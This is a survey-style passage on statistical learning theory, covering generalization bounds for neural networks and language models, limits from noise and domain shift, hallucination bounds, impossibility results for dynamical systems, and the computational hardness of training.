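Gradient descent may produce only good rules when the labels are true, even though it can reach bad ones when the labels are random. Many researchers therefore tried to prove uniform convergence for a smaller class of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the number of training examples increases. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of examples (m) from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many examples would reduce the error by about 63 percent but increase the bounds by a factor of at least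 4.8. This growth was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of a smaller class can help. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label (+1 or −1), and very many noise coordinates, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. A linear classifier multiplies the coordinates by weights, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. A single training step computes the weights by multiplying each training input by its label and adding up the results.

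The signal accumulates in the weights and pushes the total by 4 in the right direction on any input. The weights also accumulate the noise of all the training inputs. With a thousand noise coordinates for each training example, this noise typically shifts the total on a new input by only about 1, because random vectors with very many coordinates are almost perpendicular to one another. On a training input, however, the weights contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32 in the right direction. The classifier therefore gets all the training inputs and nearly all new inputs right.

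If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the signals and labels, the classifier gets every example wrong, because the noise contributes −32 on each one and the signal only +4. Yet the altered set is as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

This prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. Such a bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets, by probability. Every rule learned from a set it keeps must have an error on each kept set that is close to the rule's true error. Avoiding the problem would mean ignoring one set from each pair of original and altered sets, or half of the total probability. If δ is at most 1/4, both sets in some pair must remain. The rule learned from one of them has a true error near zero but gets every example in the other wrong. So even the tightest bound allows a gap of nearly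 100 percentage points between the error on a training set and the true error, although all the rules it covers are good.

The same thing happened with an ordinary network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as they increased the number of training examples from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

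Their proof does not cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights, and it does not establish whether photographs or text behave like the constructed data. It also suggests simplifying a trained classifier before bounding its error. Setting the noise weights in the linear example to zero leaves a classifier that still works and has few enough parameters for a classical bound to apply. However, no uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

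### Counting bits instead of rules

An older idea, dividing the permitted failure probability δ unequally among the rules, gives useful guarantees for some large networks. The proof for finite classes gave every rule an equal share, but it also works with unequal shares.

Take a rule that someone has fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n training examples by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Now assign every rule h a weight P(h), again before seeing the data, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are called a prior, and they can cover infinitely many rules as long as the rules form a list. Give rule h the share P(h) × δ of the failure probability. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

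t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than its own t. This includes whichever rule training later selects. The larger a rule's weight, the tighter its guarantee.

The length of a rule's description provides a convenient prior. Suppose a code assigns each rule a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Someone who chooses bits by flipping a coin will spell out a particular string of K bits with probability 2^(−K). The flips can never spell out two different strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the weights. For a rule described in K bits, the bound becomes

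gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

In practice, K can be the size in bits of a compressed file that stores the network, plus the bits needed to mark where the file ends (about 40 for a million-bit file). The number of weights no longer appears in the formula.

If a network compresses to a million bits (125 kilobytes) and δ is 0.01, then with a million independent examples the gap between training error and true error is at most √(693,152 / 2,000,000), or 0.59. For a yes/no question, this bound is uninformative even if the network makes no training mistakes, because random guessing has an error of 0.5. With a hundred million examples, the bound falls to 0.059, so a network with 1 percent training error has a true error of at most about 7 percent.

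Small data sets require far more compression. The weights of the small Inception network take up about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives an upper limit of 19 on the gap, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the network's description would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

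This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, so specifying one takes about 166,000 bits. A rule that fits a random labeling therefore almost always needs a description about that long or longer, which makes the gap given by the formula greater than 1. A network that has learned a real pattern may have a much shorter description.

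### Distributions over networks

PAC-Bayes theory extends this bound from a single rule to a probability distribution over rules. Someone fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. To make a prediction, the program draws a network at random from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training error by at most

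√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior P. If Q always picks the same network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the same as the previous bound.

Spreading Q over many networks can make the guarantee tighter. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in an interval of length 0.5. If Q spreads the weight evenly over that interval, the weight adds ln 4 (2 bits) to the divergence. Specifying an exact 16-bit value would add 16 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore favor networks that keep working when their weights change slightly.

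Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They trained a network in the usual way, then started from its weights and adjusted Q, a probability distribution over networks, to make the bound as small as possible. The resulting guarantee, which applies to networks drawn at random from Q, was informative for handwritten digits with their true labels but vacuous with random ones. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, too, are nearly vacuous in the examples they constructed.

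### From photographs to language models

Later work obtained guarantees for larger networks, mostly by compressing them. In 2018, Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained one at the scale of ImageNet. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, in a form that compresses well, and showed with 95 percent confidence that its error is at most 16.6 percent. Wilson cites this figure in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight.

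The theory needed some changes to cover language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum and so limits the loss. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they cannot be counted as independent examples.

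To get their first bounds for language models, they restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions and compressed the result. A second paper that year extended the guarantees to models with billions of weights. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues studied models whose size and training data were balanced to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. According to Wilson, their bounds follow the known trends in how loss falls as models and data grow. Some of the recent bounds become tighter as models gain weights, because larger trained models can be easier to compress.

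Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the method to a common way of improving a language model's reasoning. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes answers like those that passed more probable. The model chooses its words partly at random, so Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers behind those choices as part of each example.

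The researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, and trained a strong teacher version. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the original model's and within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured accuracy.

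The description length counts only the changes to the original model. For the 456,285 mathematics questions, the reported penalty corresponds to roughly 5,000 to 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. Because the original model is part of the prior, the guarantee holds only if that model was not trained on the same questions. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, and applies only to new questions from the same source.

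A good prior can help even when there is very little data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for a short instruction that would make it recognize hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction. With at most 160 labeled examples, the error of the instruction "Is this hate speech?" was guaranteed to be at most 46.8 percent, and its actual test error was 11.2 percent.

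### Guarantees for unmodified networks

Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomized network, but people usually want to know about the original. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error by comparing it with a simpler substitute. Whenever the original gives a wrong answer, either the substitute is also wrong or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the substitute's error plus the probability that they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels.

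For a network with 5.84 percent test error on CIFAR-10, a compressed substitute gave an upper bound of 35.06 percent on the error. The tightest bound, 17.36 percent, came from a substitute trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10^21 percent. On MNIST, the original network had a test error of 0.50 percent, and the tightest bound was 1.79 percent.

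The compressed CIFAR-10 substitute shows how such a guarantee can arise. Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the training images, then used about 30 bytes to describe only the later adjustments, which improved it little, if at all. Its own guarantee of about 20 percent therefore amounted to nearly an ordinary test of a network that had already learned the task, using the other half of the images.

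Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim much tighter bounds for 30 networks trained on ImageNet. For one network with a validation error of 20 percent, they report a guaranteed error of at most 30 percent. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions and counts the examples in each, but in the formula they compute, only the training error depends on the network. A table that stores all the training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer for every other image has no training error, so the formula would give it a low error bound too. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for every rule chosen using the training data, although the theorem asserts that it does. Bazinet and colleagues computed this bound for their CIFAR-10 network, using separate images for the regions, and got 90.58 percent, about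 the error rate of random guessing.

### Is generalization still a mystery?

Researchers disagree about how much these bounds explain. In 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* found no satisfactory explanation of why networks with more weights than examples generalize. Wilson argues that the explanation had been available for decades and that Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not require rethinking generalization.

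Wilson's argument starts from what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that a learner allows a very flexible class of rules but prefers the simpler ones among those that fit the data. For example, a polynomial with powers up to 150 can pass through almost any set of points. If training penalizes the higher powers more heavily, it produces nearly a straight line when the points lie on one, and uses the higher powers only when the lower ones don't fit well. This model can fit pure noise and still predict well on structured data, as the networks in the random-label experiment did. Wilson also reproduced the partly randomized CIFAR-10 results with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is not a neural network.

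The description-length bound guarantees that a network that fits the data well and has a short description will probably predict well, however many other rules it could have represented. Wilson cites evidence that networks are biased toward simple rules. In one study, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network that fit the training data, and it generalized about as well as one trained by gradient descent. This suggests that most weight settings that fit the data also generalize well. Wilson suggests that adding weights increases the share of fitting settings that generalize well, which would explain why very large networks often predict better than medium-sized ones. But he considers it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple rules.

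Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. Whether they are compressible depends on the data. Classical theory derives a small gap from the simplicity of the class without assuming anything about the data distribution, but Wilson's explanation assumes that real data have simple patterns of the right kind. Calling the preference "Occam's razor" does not justify that assumption.

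They also point out that the simplicity of a single rule depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson replies that translating between two programming languages takes a program of at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. That is true of large data sets. With a hundred million examples, one extra kilobyte raises the guaranteed gap by at most about half a percentage point, but with only 50,000 examples it can raise the gap by as much as 24 points.

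Zhang and colleagues' results also show that the size of a model's weights, a seemingly natural measure of simplicity, can be a poor guide to test error. They fit MNIST with a linear method that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data. After they preprocessed the images, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, which should indicate a more complex rule, but the test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

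The bound is a theorem and does not assume that the world is simple. If training produces a rule with a long description, the guarantee just becomes vacuous. Wilson is right that a large class of rules is compatible with a good guarantee. But the theorem does not predict that training on photographs or text will find a compressible network, and that part of the explanation depends on the data.

Another objection is that a researcher can compute these guarantees only after training the network, compressing it and measuring its training error, so they can't show in advance how many examples a new task will need. They are also usually weaker than the guarantee from an ordinary test on new examples. If a network got 5.84 percent of 9,000 new labeled images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee a true error of at most 7.4 percent with 99 percent confidence. Bazinet and colleagues' best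 guarantee for a network with that test error was a true error of at most 17.36 percent.

Another difficulty is that a guarantee for the compressed network does not automatically apply to the original. Wilson replies that compressed versions often perform nearly as well, that being able to compress a network is itself informative, and that some recent bounds for language models do not rely on this kind of compression.

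### Why an upper bound on error is not a ceiling

All these guarantees limit how badly a network can do. The bound of 16.6 percent for CIFAR-10 means that the error is probably no higher than that, so accuracy is probably at least 83.4 percent. The error could still be 10 percent or 1 percent. Even a perfectly tight bound would only match the error of one network. Another network, or the same one after more training, could do better.

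A loose bound may also reflect a poor choice of prior. Madras and colleagues evaluated the instruction "Does this input contain hate speech?" with two priors. The upper bound on the error, adjusted to 160 examples, was 81.8 percent with a prior that ignored the task and 64.4 percent with one that mentioned hate speech detection. The test error was 14.5 percent in both cases, because the instruction and the model were the same.

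In the random-label experiment, each image gets one of ten labels at random, so no learner can have an expected error below 90 percent on new images, however large its network or training set. This hard limit would also apply to a network that could be compressed to a few hundred bits.

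## When the examples do not determine the answer

Random labels impose a limit that no amount of data or computing power can remove. Milder limits arise whenever several answers fit everything the learner can observe. Most of these limits apply to any learner with the same information, including a person.

### Noisy labels

When patients with the same 20 attributes differ in whether they are ill, the best possible rule gives each description the label that is more common among the patients who fit it. The error of this rule is called the Bayes error. If a fraction η(x) of the patients with description x are ill, the Bayes error is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over all patients.

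Suppose half the patients have a fever and 80 percent of them are ill, while only 10 percent of the others are ill. If the other attributes carry no information, the best rule answers "ill" exactly when there is a fever, and its error is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

More examples would only give better estimates of the 80 and 10 percent. A doctor who knew nothing else about the patients would also be wrong at least 15 percent of the time. But a new measurement can lower the limit. With a blood test that detects 95 percent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones, the Bayes error falls to 7.75 percent.

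A model may have a higher minimum error because it ignores part of the input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model treats them identically and is wrong at least half the time if they are equally common. A model that reads the whole sentence can get both right. But even the full preceding text rarely determines the next word in ordinary writing, which is why formulas for a language model's loss include a term that more data and computing do not reduce.

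A learner can sometimes recover the truth even when the recorded labels are noisy. Suppose the illness follows a conjunction exactly, but a clerk reverses 10 percent of the labels at random. No rule can be expected to match more than 90 percent of the recorded labels. But the true conjunction matches more of them than any rule that differs from it on a noticeable share of patients, so a learner with enough examples can find a rule that is right about nearly every patient.

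With a fixed number of examples, enough noise can make the true rule impossible to identify. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) studied data generated by a mathematical formula with added noise. They found a transition between a low-noise phase, in which a learner can identify the formula, and a high-noise phase, in which no method can. In both phases, choosing among formulas by their probability given the data still led to the best possible predictions, so a learner that fails to find the true formula does not necessarily predict badly.

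### When new cases come from a different source

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studies learning when new examples do not come from the training distribution, a case that a PAC guarantee does not cover.

Suppose a learner trains on patients from one hospital and someone then uses its rule at another. Write e₁(h) for the probability that rule h is wrong about a random patient at the first hospital, and e₂(h) for the same probability at the second. For every rule h in the hypothesis class H,

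e₂(h) ≤ e₁(h) + D + λ.

D measures how much the two groups of patients differ. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the patients at each hospital, and D is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of e₁(g) + e₂(g) over all rules g in H, so it is small only if some single rule works well at both hospitals.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. As with a network and its simpler substitute, e₂(h) is at most e₂(g) plus the probability that h and g disagree at the second hospital. The probability that they disagree is at most D higher there than at the first hospital. At the first hospital, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, which has probability at most e₁(h) + e₁(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

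More training examples can reduce e₁(h), but they leave D and λ unchanged. If the hospitals have identical patients but the second swaps the codes for "ill" and "not ill", D is zero and λ is 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that a large λ removes any guarantee that the original rule will work in the new setting.

Even when λ is zero, the training data may not determine the answer. Suppose H contains just two rules, "fever" and "rash", and one of them is correct at both hospitals. At the first hospital, every patient has either both symptoms or neither, so the training data are the same whichever rule is correct, however many examples the learner collects. At the second hospital, 40 percent of patients have exactly one of the symptoms, and the rules disagree on all of them. Whatever the learner outputs, its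 error rate there if "fever" is correct and its error rate if "rash" is correct add up to at least 40 percent, so at least one of them is 20 percent or more.

If the learner picks "fever" and the truth is "rash", its error is 40 percent, the maximum the bound allows (e₁ = 0, D = 0.4, λ = 0). If it happens to pick the correct rule, its error is zero. Both possibilities produce the same data, and that fact, not the bound, proves a limit here. The limit applies to people as well as networks, although a doctor may know from elsewhere which symptom matters. A single labeled patient with a fever and no rash would also show which rule is correct.

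Scientists who try to recover equations from measurements can face the same ambiguity. Suppose a point moves around the circle x² + y² = 1, with horizontal velocity −y and vertical velocity x. The expression x² + y² − 1 is zero on the circle, so adding it to either formula changes the predictions only off the circle. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) shows that different equations can generate identical behavior in non-chaotic systems. But the motion of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, determines its equations uniquely, even though chaos makes its distant future hard to predict.

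### Why language models make false statements

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

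The extended proof relates generating statements to classifying them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text contains only statements from V. Now consider a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If this classifier's error is c, then

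probability of generating a false statement ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The quantity δ measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the source text.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each false statement it accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the valid statements it rejects make up a share r of the source text, they add r/2 to c. The model must then generate rejected statements, valid and false together, with a total probability of at least r − δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the false ones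 account for the rest.

Training on text tends to make δ small. If the model assigned the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by a common factor would lower its loss. Training will therefore usually make that change if the model is flexible enough.

For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. If we remove a random training example, the remaining examples lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the probability that the next example will contain a fact missing from the training data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

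If 20 percent of the examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, about 20 percent of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model answers these questions about as often as the training text would, but it has to guess, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives an error rate of at least 18.0 percent, with 99 percent confidence. They also describe an efficient algorithm with an error rate of at most 20.1 percent, so the bound is nearly tight.

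This argument doesn't apply to facts that follow a pattern, such as which of two numbers is larger, or to facts that appear many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places. The theorem does not make those errors unavoidable, and a database of titles would be more reliable than a neural network. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor representation of the facts may cause the errors.

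### What changes when a model can abstain

A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. So hallucination is not inevitable for every AI system, but the bound applies to any learner that imitates the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a neural network. A person who had to imitate the same text with the same knowledge would make the same errors, but people can decline to answer. A program that looks up someone's birthday online has information that the learner in the theorem lacks.

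Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the bound. A calibrated model reproduces how often "I don't know" appears in the text, but it does not learn to abstain precisely when it lacks the answer. Developers can encourage that in later training, though this makes the model less calibrated. According to Kalai and colleagues, however, most tests discourage it by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

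Their 2026 experiment measured the trade-off on 4,326 factual questions. They had each of four models answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions but reduced correct answers from 49 to 42 percent. A test that counts only correct answers would rank the version that abstains lower. If the test also subtracts one point for each wrong answer, abstaining raises GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

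The birthday bound depends on having finitely many examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers what happens as the examples continue forever. A program sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language in a known collection, and must produce new valid strings. If the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some method makes only finitely many mistakes. This includes the collection of all languages that computer programs can recognize, because the programs can be numbered. Some collections too large to number require infinitely many mistakes, though these can become ever rarer. For others, no method succeeds even if it is allowed an arbitrarily high rate of mistakes.

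### Dynamical systems that defeat every algorithm

Unlimited data can also fail to settle a question about a system that evolves without randomness. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (*Nature Communications*, July 2026), Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko proved this for certain questions about long-term behavior.

In their model, a system has a state x, such as the position and speed of a pendulum, and an unknown function F gives the next state, F(x). The learner can measure F to any precision at an infinite list of points, which includes points arbitrarily close to every state. It must find the system's Koopman spectrum, which describes patterns of oscillation, growth and decay. Roughly, a number λ belongs to the spectrum if some quantity computed from the state is multiplied by almost exactly λ at every step. If λ is 0.9, the quantity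 shrinks by about 10 percent per step. Complex values of λ describe oscillations.

Colbrook and colleagues proved their main impossibility result for two classes of systems. One contains the continuous, reversible systems on a disk that preserve area, as an idealized frictionless system does. The other contains smooth, reversible systems on an interval, with fixed limits on their derivatives. For either class, no algorithm that keeps refining its answer as data accumulate converges to the correct spectrum on every system. If the algorithm makes random choices, its probability of converging to the correct spectrum is still at most 50 percent on at least one system in the class.

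The proof for the disk takes a given algorithm and constructs a system on which it fails. At any stage, the algorithm has used only finitely many measurements, so F can change between the measured points without contradicting them. A small change in F can have a large effect on the spectrum. For example, if F rotates the disk by exactly a third of a turn, every point returns after three steps and the spectrum has three values. If F rotates it by an irrational fraction of a turn very close to a third, the spectrum fills a whole circle. The construction repeatedly runs the algorithm until its output is close to the current system's spectrum, then changes the system so that this output is wrong. The changes shrink quickly enough that the systems converge to a single system in the class, on which the algorithm's output never converges to the correct answer.

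This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because the system stays fixed while the amount of data grows without limit. But as in that theorem, each algorithm fails on a system constructed to make it fail. Colbrook and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm designed for one known system may succeed.

Extra knowledge can also make the task possible. If the system preserves area or volume and the learner knows a limit on how far apart F can send nearby states, there is an algorithm that always converges and gives a bound on its error. Without this knowledge, a learner can still approach the answer by taking several limits in order, such as letting the number of measurements go to infinity before increasing the number of quantities it analyzes. For continuous systems in general, three such limits are necessary and sufficient. The learner cannot tell from any finite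 amount of data when to move from one limit to the next, so this procedure is not an ordinary algorithm that simply improves with more data.

The theorem applies to every algorithm, including neural network training, and to every kind of computer. It would also limit a person who followed a fixed procedure with the same measurements. But the theorem is about the spectrum, and predicting the next state is easier. In these classes F is continuous, so a learner can predict the next state from any point by using the next state recorded for the nearest measured point. As the measurements become denser and more precise, the error of these predictions shrinks to zero everywhere.

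Colbrook and colleagues also tested their methods on satellite records of Arctic sea ice. When forecasting more than a month ahead, their model predicted which areas would have ice more accurately than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million parameters. Their model had at most 260,100 parameters and trained on a laptop in under a second.

The University of Cambridge said the result shows that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve some problems, however much data it has. That is accurate for the tasks and classes in the theorem. The university also suggested that the same instability may explain why chatbots invent facts, but the paper offers this only as a possible analogy and proves nothing about language models.

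### When mathematics cannot settle whether learning is possible

In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that for one learning problem the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that a learner exists. In the problem, an unknown distribution gives all its probability to finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. After seeing a random sample, the learner must choose a finite set of numbers that probably contains most of the probability. The required sample size may not depend on the distribution. A learner exists if the continuum hypothesis holds, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Other assumptions that are equally compatible with the axioms rule out any learner. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies such results as limits on deduction. The proof treats a learner as any mathematical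 function from samples to sets, even one that no computer could carry out. The result does not affect PAC learning of yes/no rules, where a class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. It also does not limit a real network or a person working with numbers of fixed precision. If each number has 64 bits, there are only 2^64 possibilities, and the learner can choose them all.

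## When enough examples exist but finding the rule takes too long

When the examples are enough to single out a good rule, the learner still has to find it. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that this search is NP-hard for a neural network with only three nodes. Their proof does not apply if the learner may use a larger network. A later argument, based on cryptography, applies to every fast learner, whatever kind of rule it outputs.

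### Fitting a three-node network

Blum and Rivest's network has n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each hidden or output node is a threshold node, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total exceeds a cutoff. The problem is to decide, given a list of labeled examples, whether any choice of weights and cutoffs makes the network label all of them correctly.

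The proof translates a coloring puzzle, already known to be NP-hard, into training examples. The puzzle is to decide whether n objects can each be colored red or blue so that every group in a given list contains both colors. Blum (2022), in *Computational Hardness of Learning*, shows the translation for the case where the output node is an AND gate, which accepts an input only if both hidden nodes do. The network has one input for each object. The positive examples are the all-zero input and, for each group, the input with 1s only for its members. The negative examples are the inputs with a single 1.

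If a valid coloring exists, two hidden nodes can fit these examples. The "red" node gives weight 1 to each red object and −n to each blue one, and accepts an input if the total is at most 1/2. It rejects each red object on its own but accepts every group, because each group contains a blue object whose weight of −n outweighs the combined weight of the red ones. The "blue" node does the same with the colors exchanged. Together they reject each object on its own and accept every group.

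Conversely, any two nodes that fit the examples yield a coloring. An object is red if the first node rejects it on its own, and blue otherwise, in which case the second node must reject it. No group can be all red. The first node accepts the all-zero input, so its cutoff is at least zero. If every member of a group were red, each member's weight would exceed that cutoff, and so would their total. The first node would then reject the group, which it must accept as a positive example. A fast method for fitting the network would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

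With three objects and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no coloring works, because two of the three objects must share a color. So no AND of two threshold nodes fits the seven corresponding examples. An OR does fit them if one hidden node accepts inputs with no 1s and the other accepts inputs with at least two. Blum and Rivest therefore added a few examples that force the output node to act as an AND gate.

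Their theorem concerns one small architecture, and it requires a perfect fit. Like any NP-hardness result, it also describes only the worst case.

The theorem also limits proper PAC learning, where the learner must output a network of this form. If each of the m examples in the translation has probability 1/m and the permitted error ε is below 1/m, a single mistake exceeds ε, so a successful learner must fit every example. A fast proper learner would therefore solve the coloring puzzle quickly with high probability, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

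### Changing the form of the answer

An improper learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate, and this freedom can make a hard problem easy. The standard example is the three-term DNF formula, an OR of three conjunctions. In the clinic, such a rule might be "fever and no rash, or cough and fatigue, or headache and nausea". Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding a three-term DNF formula that fits given examples is NP-hard. Their proof translates the problem of coloring a network of points with three colors into the problem of finding such a formula, where each term corresponds to one color.

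But every such formula can also be written another way. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Each bracket contains one condition from each term, so a formula with three terms becomes a 3-CNF formula, an AND of brackets with at most three conditions each.

With 20 attributes, there are only 9,920 different brackets, excluding those that are always true. The learner can treat each bracket as a new attribute and run the elimination algorithm for conjunctions, which quickly finds a formula that fits all the examples.

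The learner may end up with a 3-CNF formula that no three-term DNF formula matches, which is why this counts as improper learning. The larger class also raises the number of examples required by the finite-class formula, from about 1,400 for three-term DNF formulas to about 138,000 for 3-CNF formulas, for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Processing those 138,000 examples takes at most 1.4 billion checks of a bracket against an example, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. Blum gives a similar case with AND and OR swapped, in which an AND of two OR clauses is hard to fit in its own form but easy to learn as an OR of two-condition terms.

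The same workaround applies to neural networks. Blum and Rivest described a hard-to-train network that could be replaced with a more powerful one that is easier to train. In the example with three objects, adding a third hidden node is enough, because each node can then reject one object. Zhang and colleagues proved that a large enough network can fit any labels. A fit therefore always exists, whatever the answer to the coloring puzzle, so the reduction no longer works.

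Fitting the examples doesn't guarantee good predictions, so this alone doesn't make the original class easy to learn. No polynomial-time learner is known even for an AND of two threshold nodes. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this problem whose running time is below exponential in n. The algorithm works for every distribution, but the exponent in its running time still grows as √n times a power of log n. A proof that no learner can do much better would have to show that prediction itself is hard.

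### Rules that no fast learner can predict

Cryptography provides rules of this kind, called pseudorandom functions, each of which depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are chosen at random, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the idea in 1984.

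The cipher AES-128, for example, uses a 128-bit key to turn one 128-bit block into another, and cryptographers believe the results look random to anyone without the key. Suppose the label of an input is the first bit of its encrypted version. There are 2^128 possible keys, so by the finite-class formula, 1,867 examples are enough to have 99 percent confidence that any key that fits them has an error of at most 5 percent. But finding such a key by trial and error could require testing 3 × 10^38 keys.

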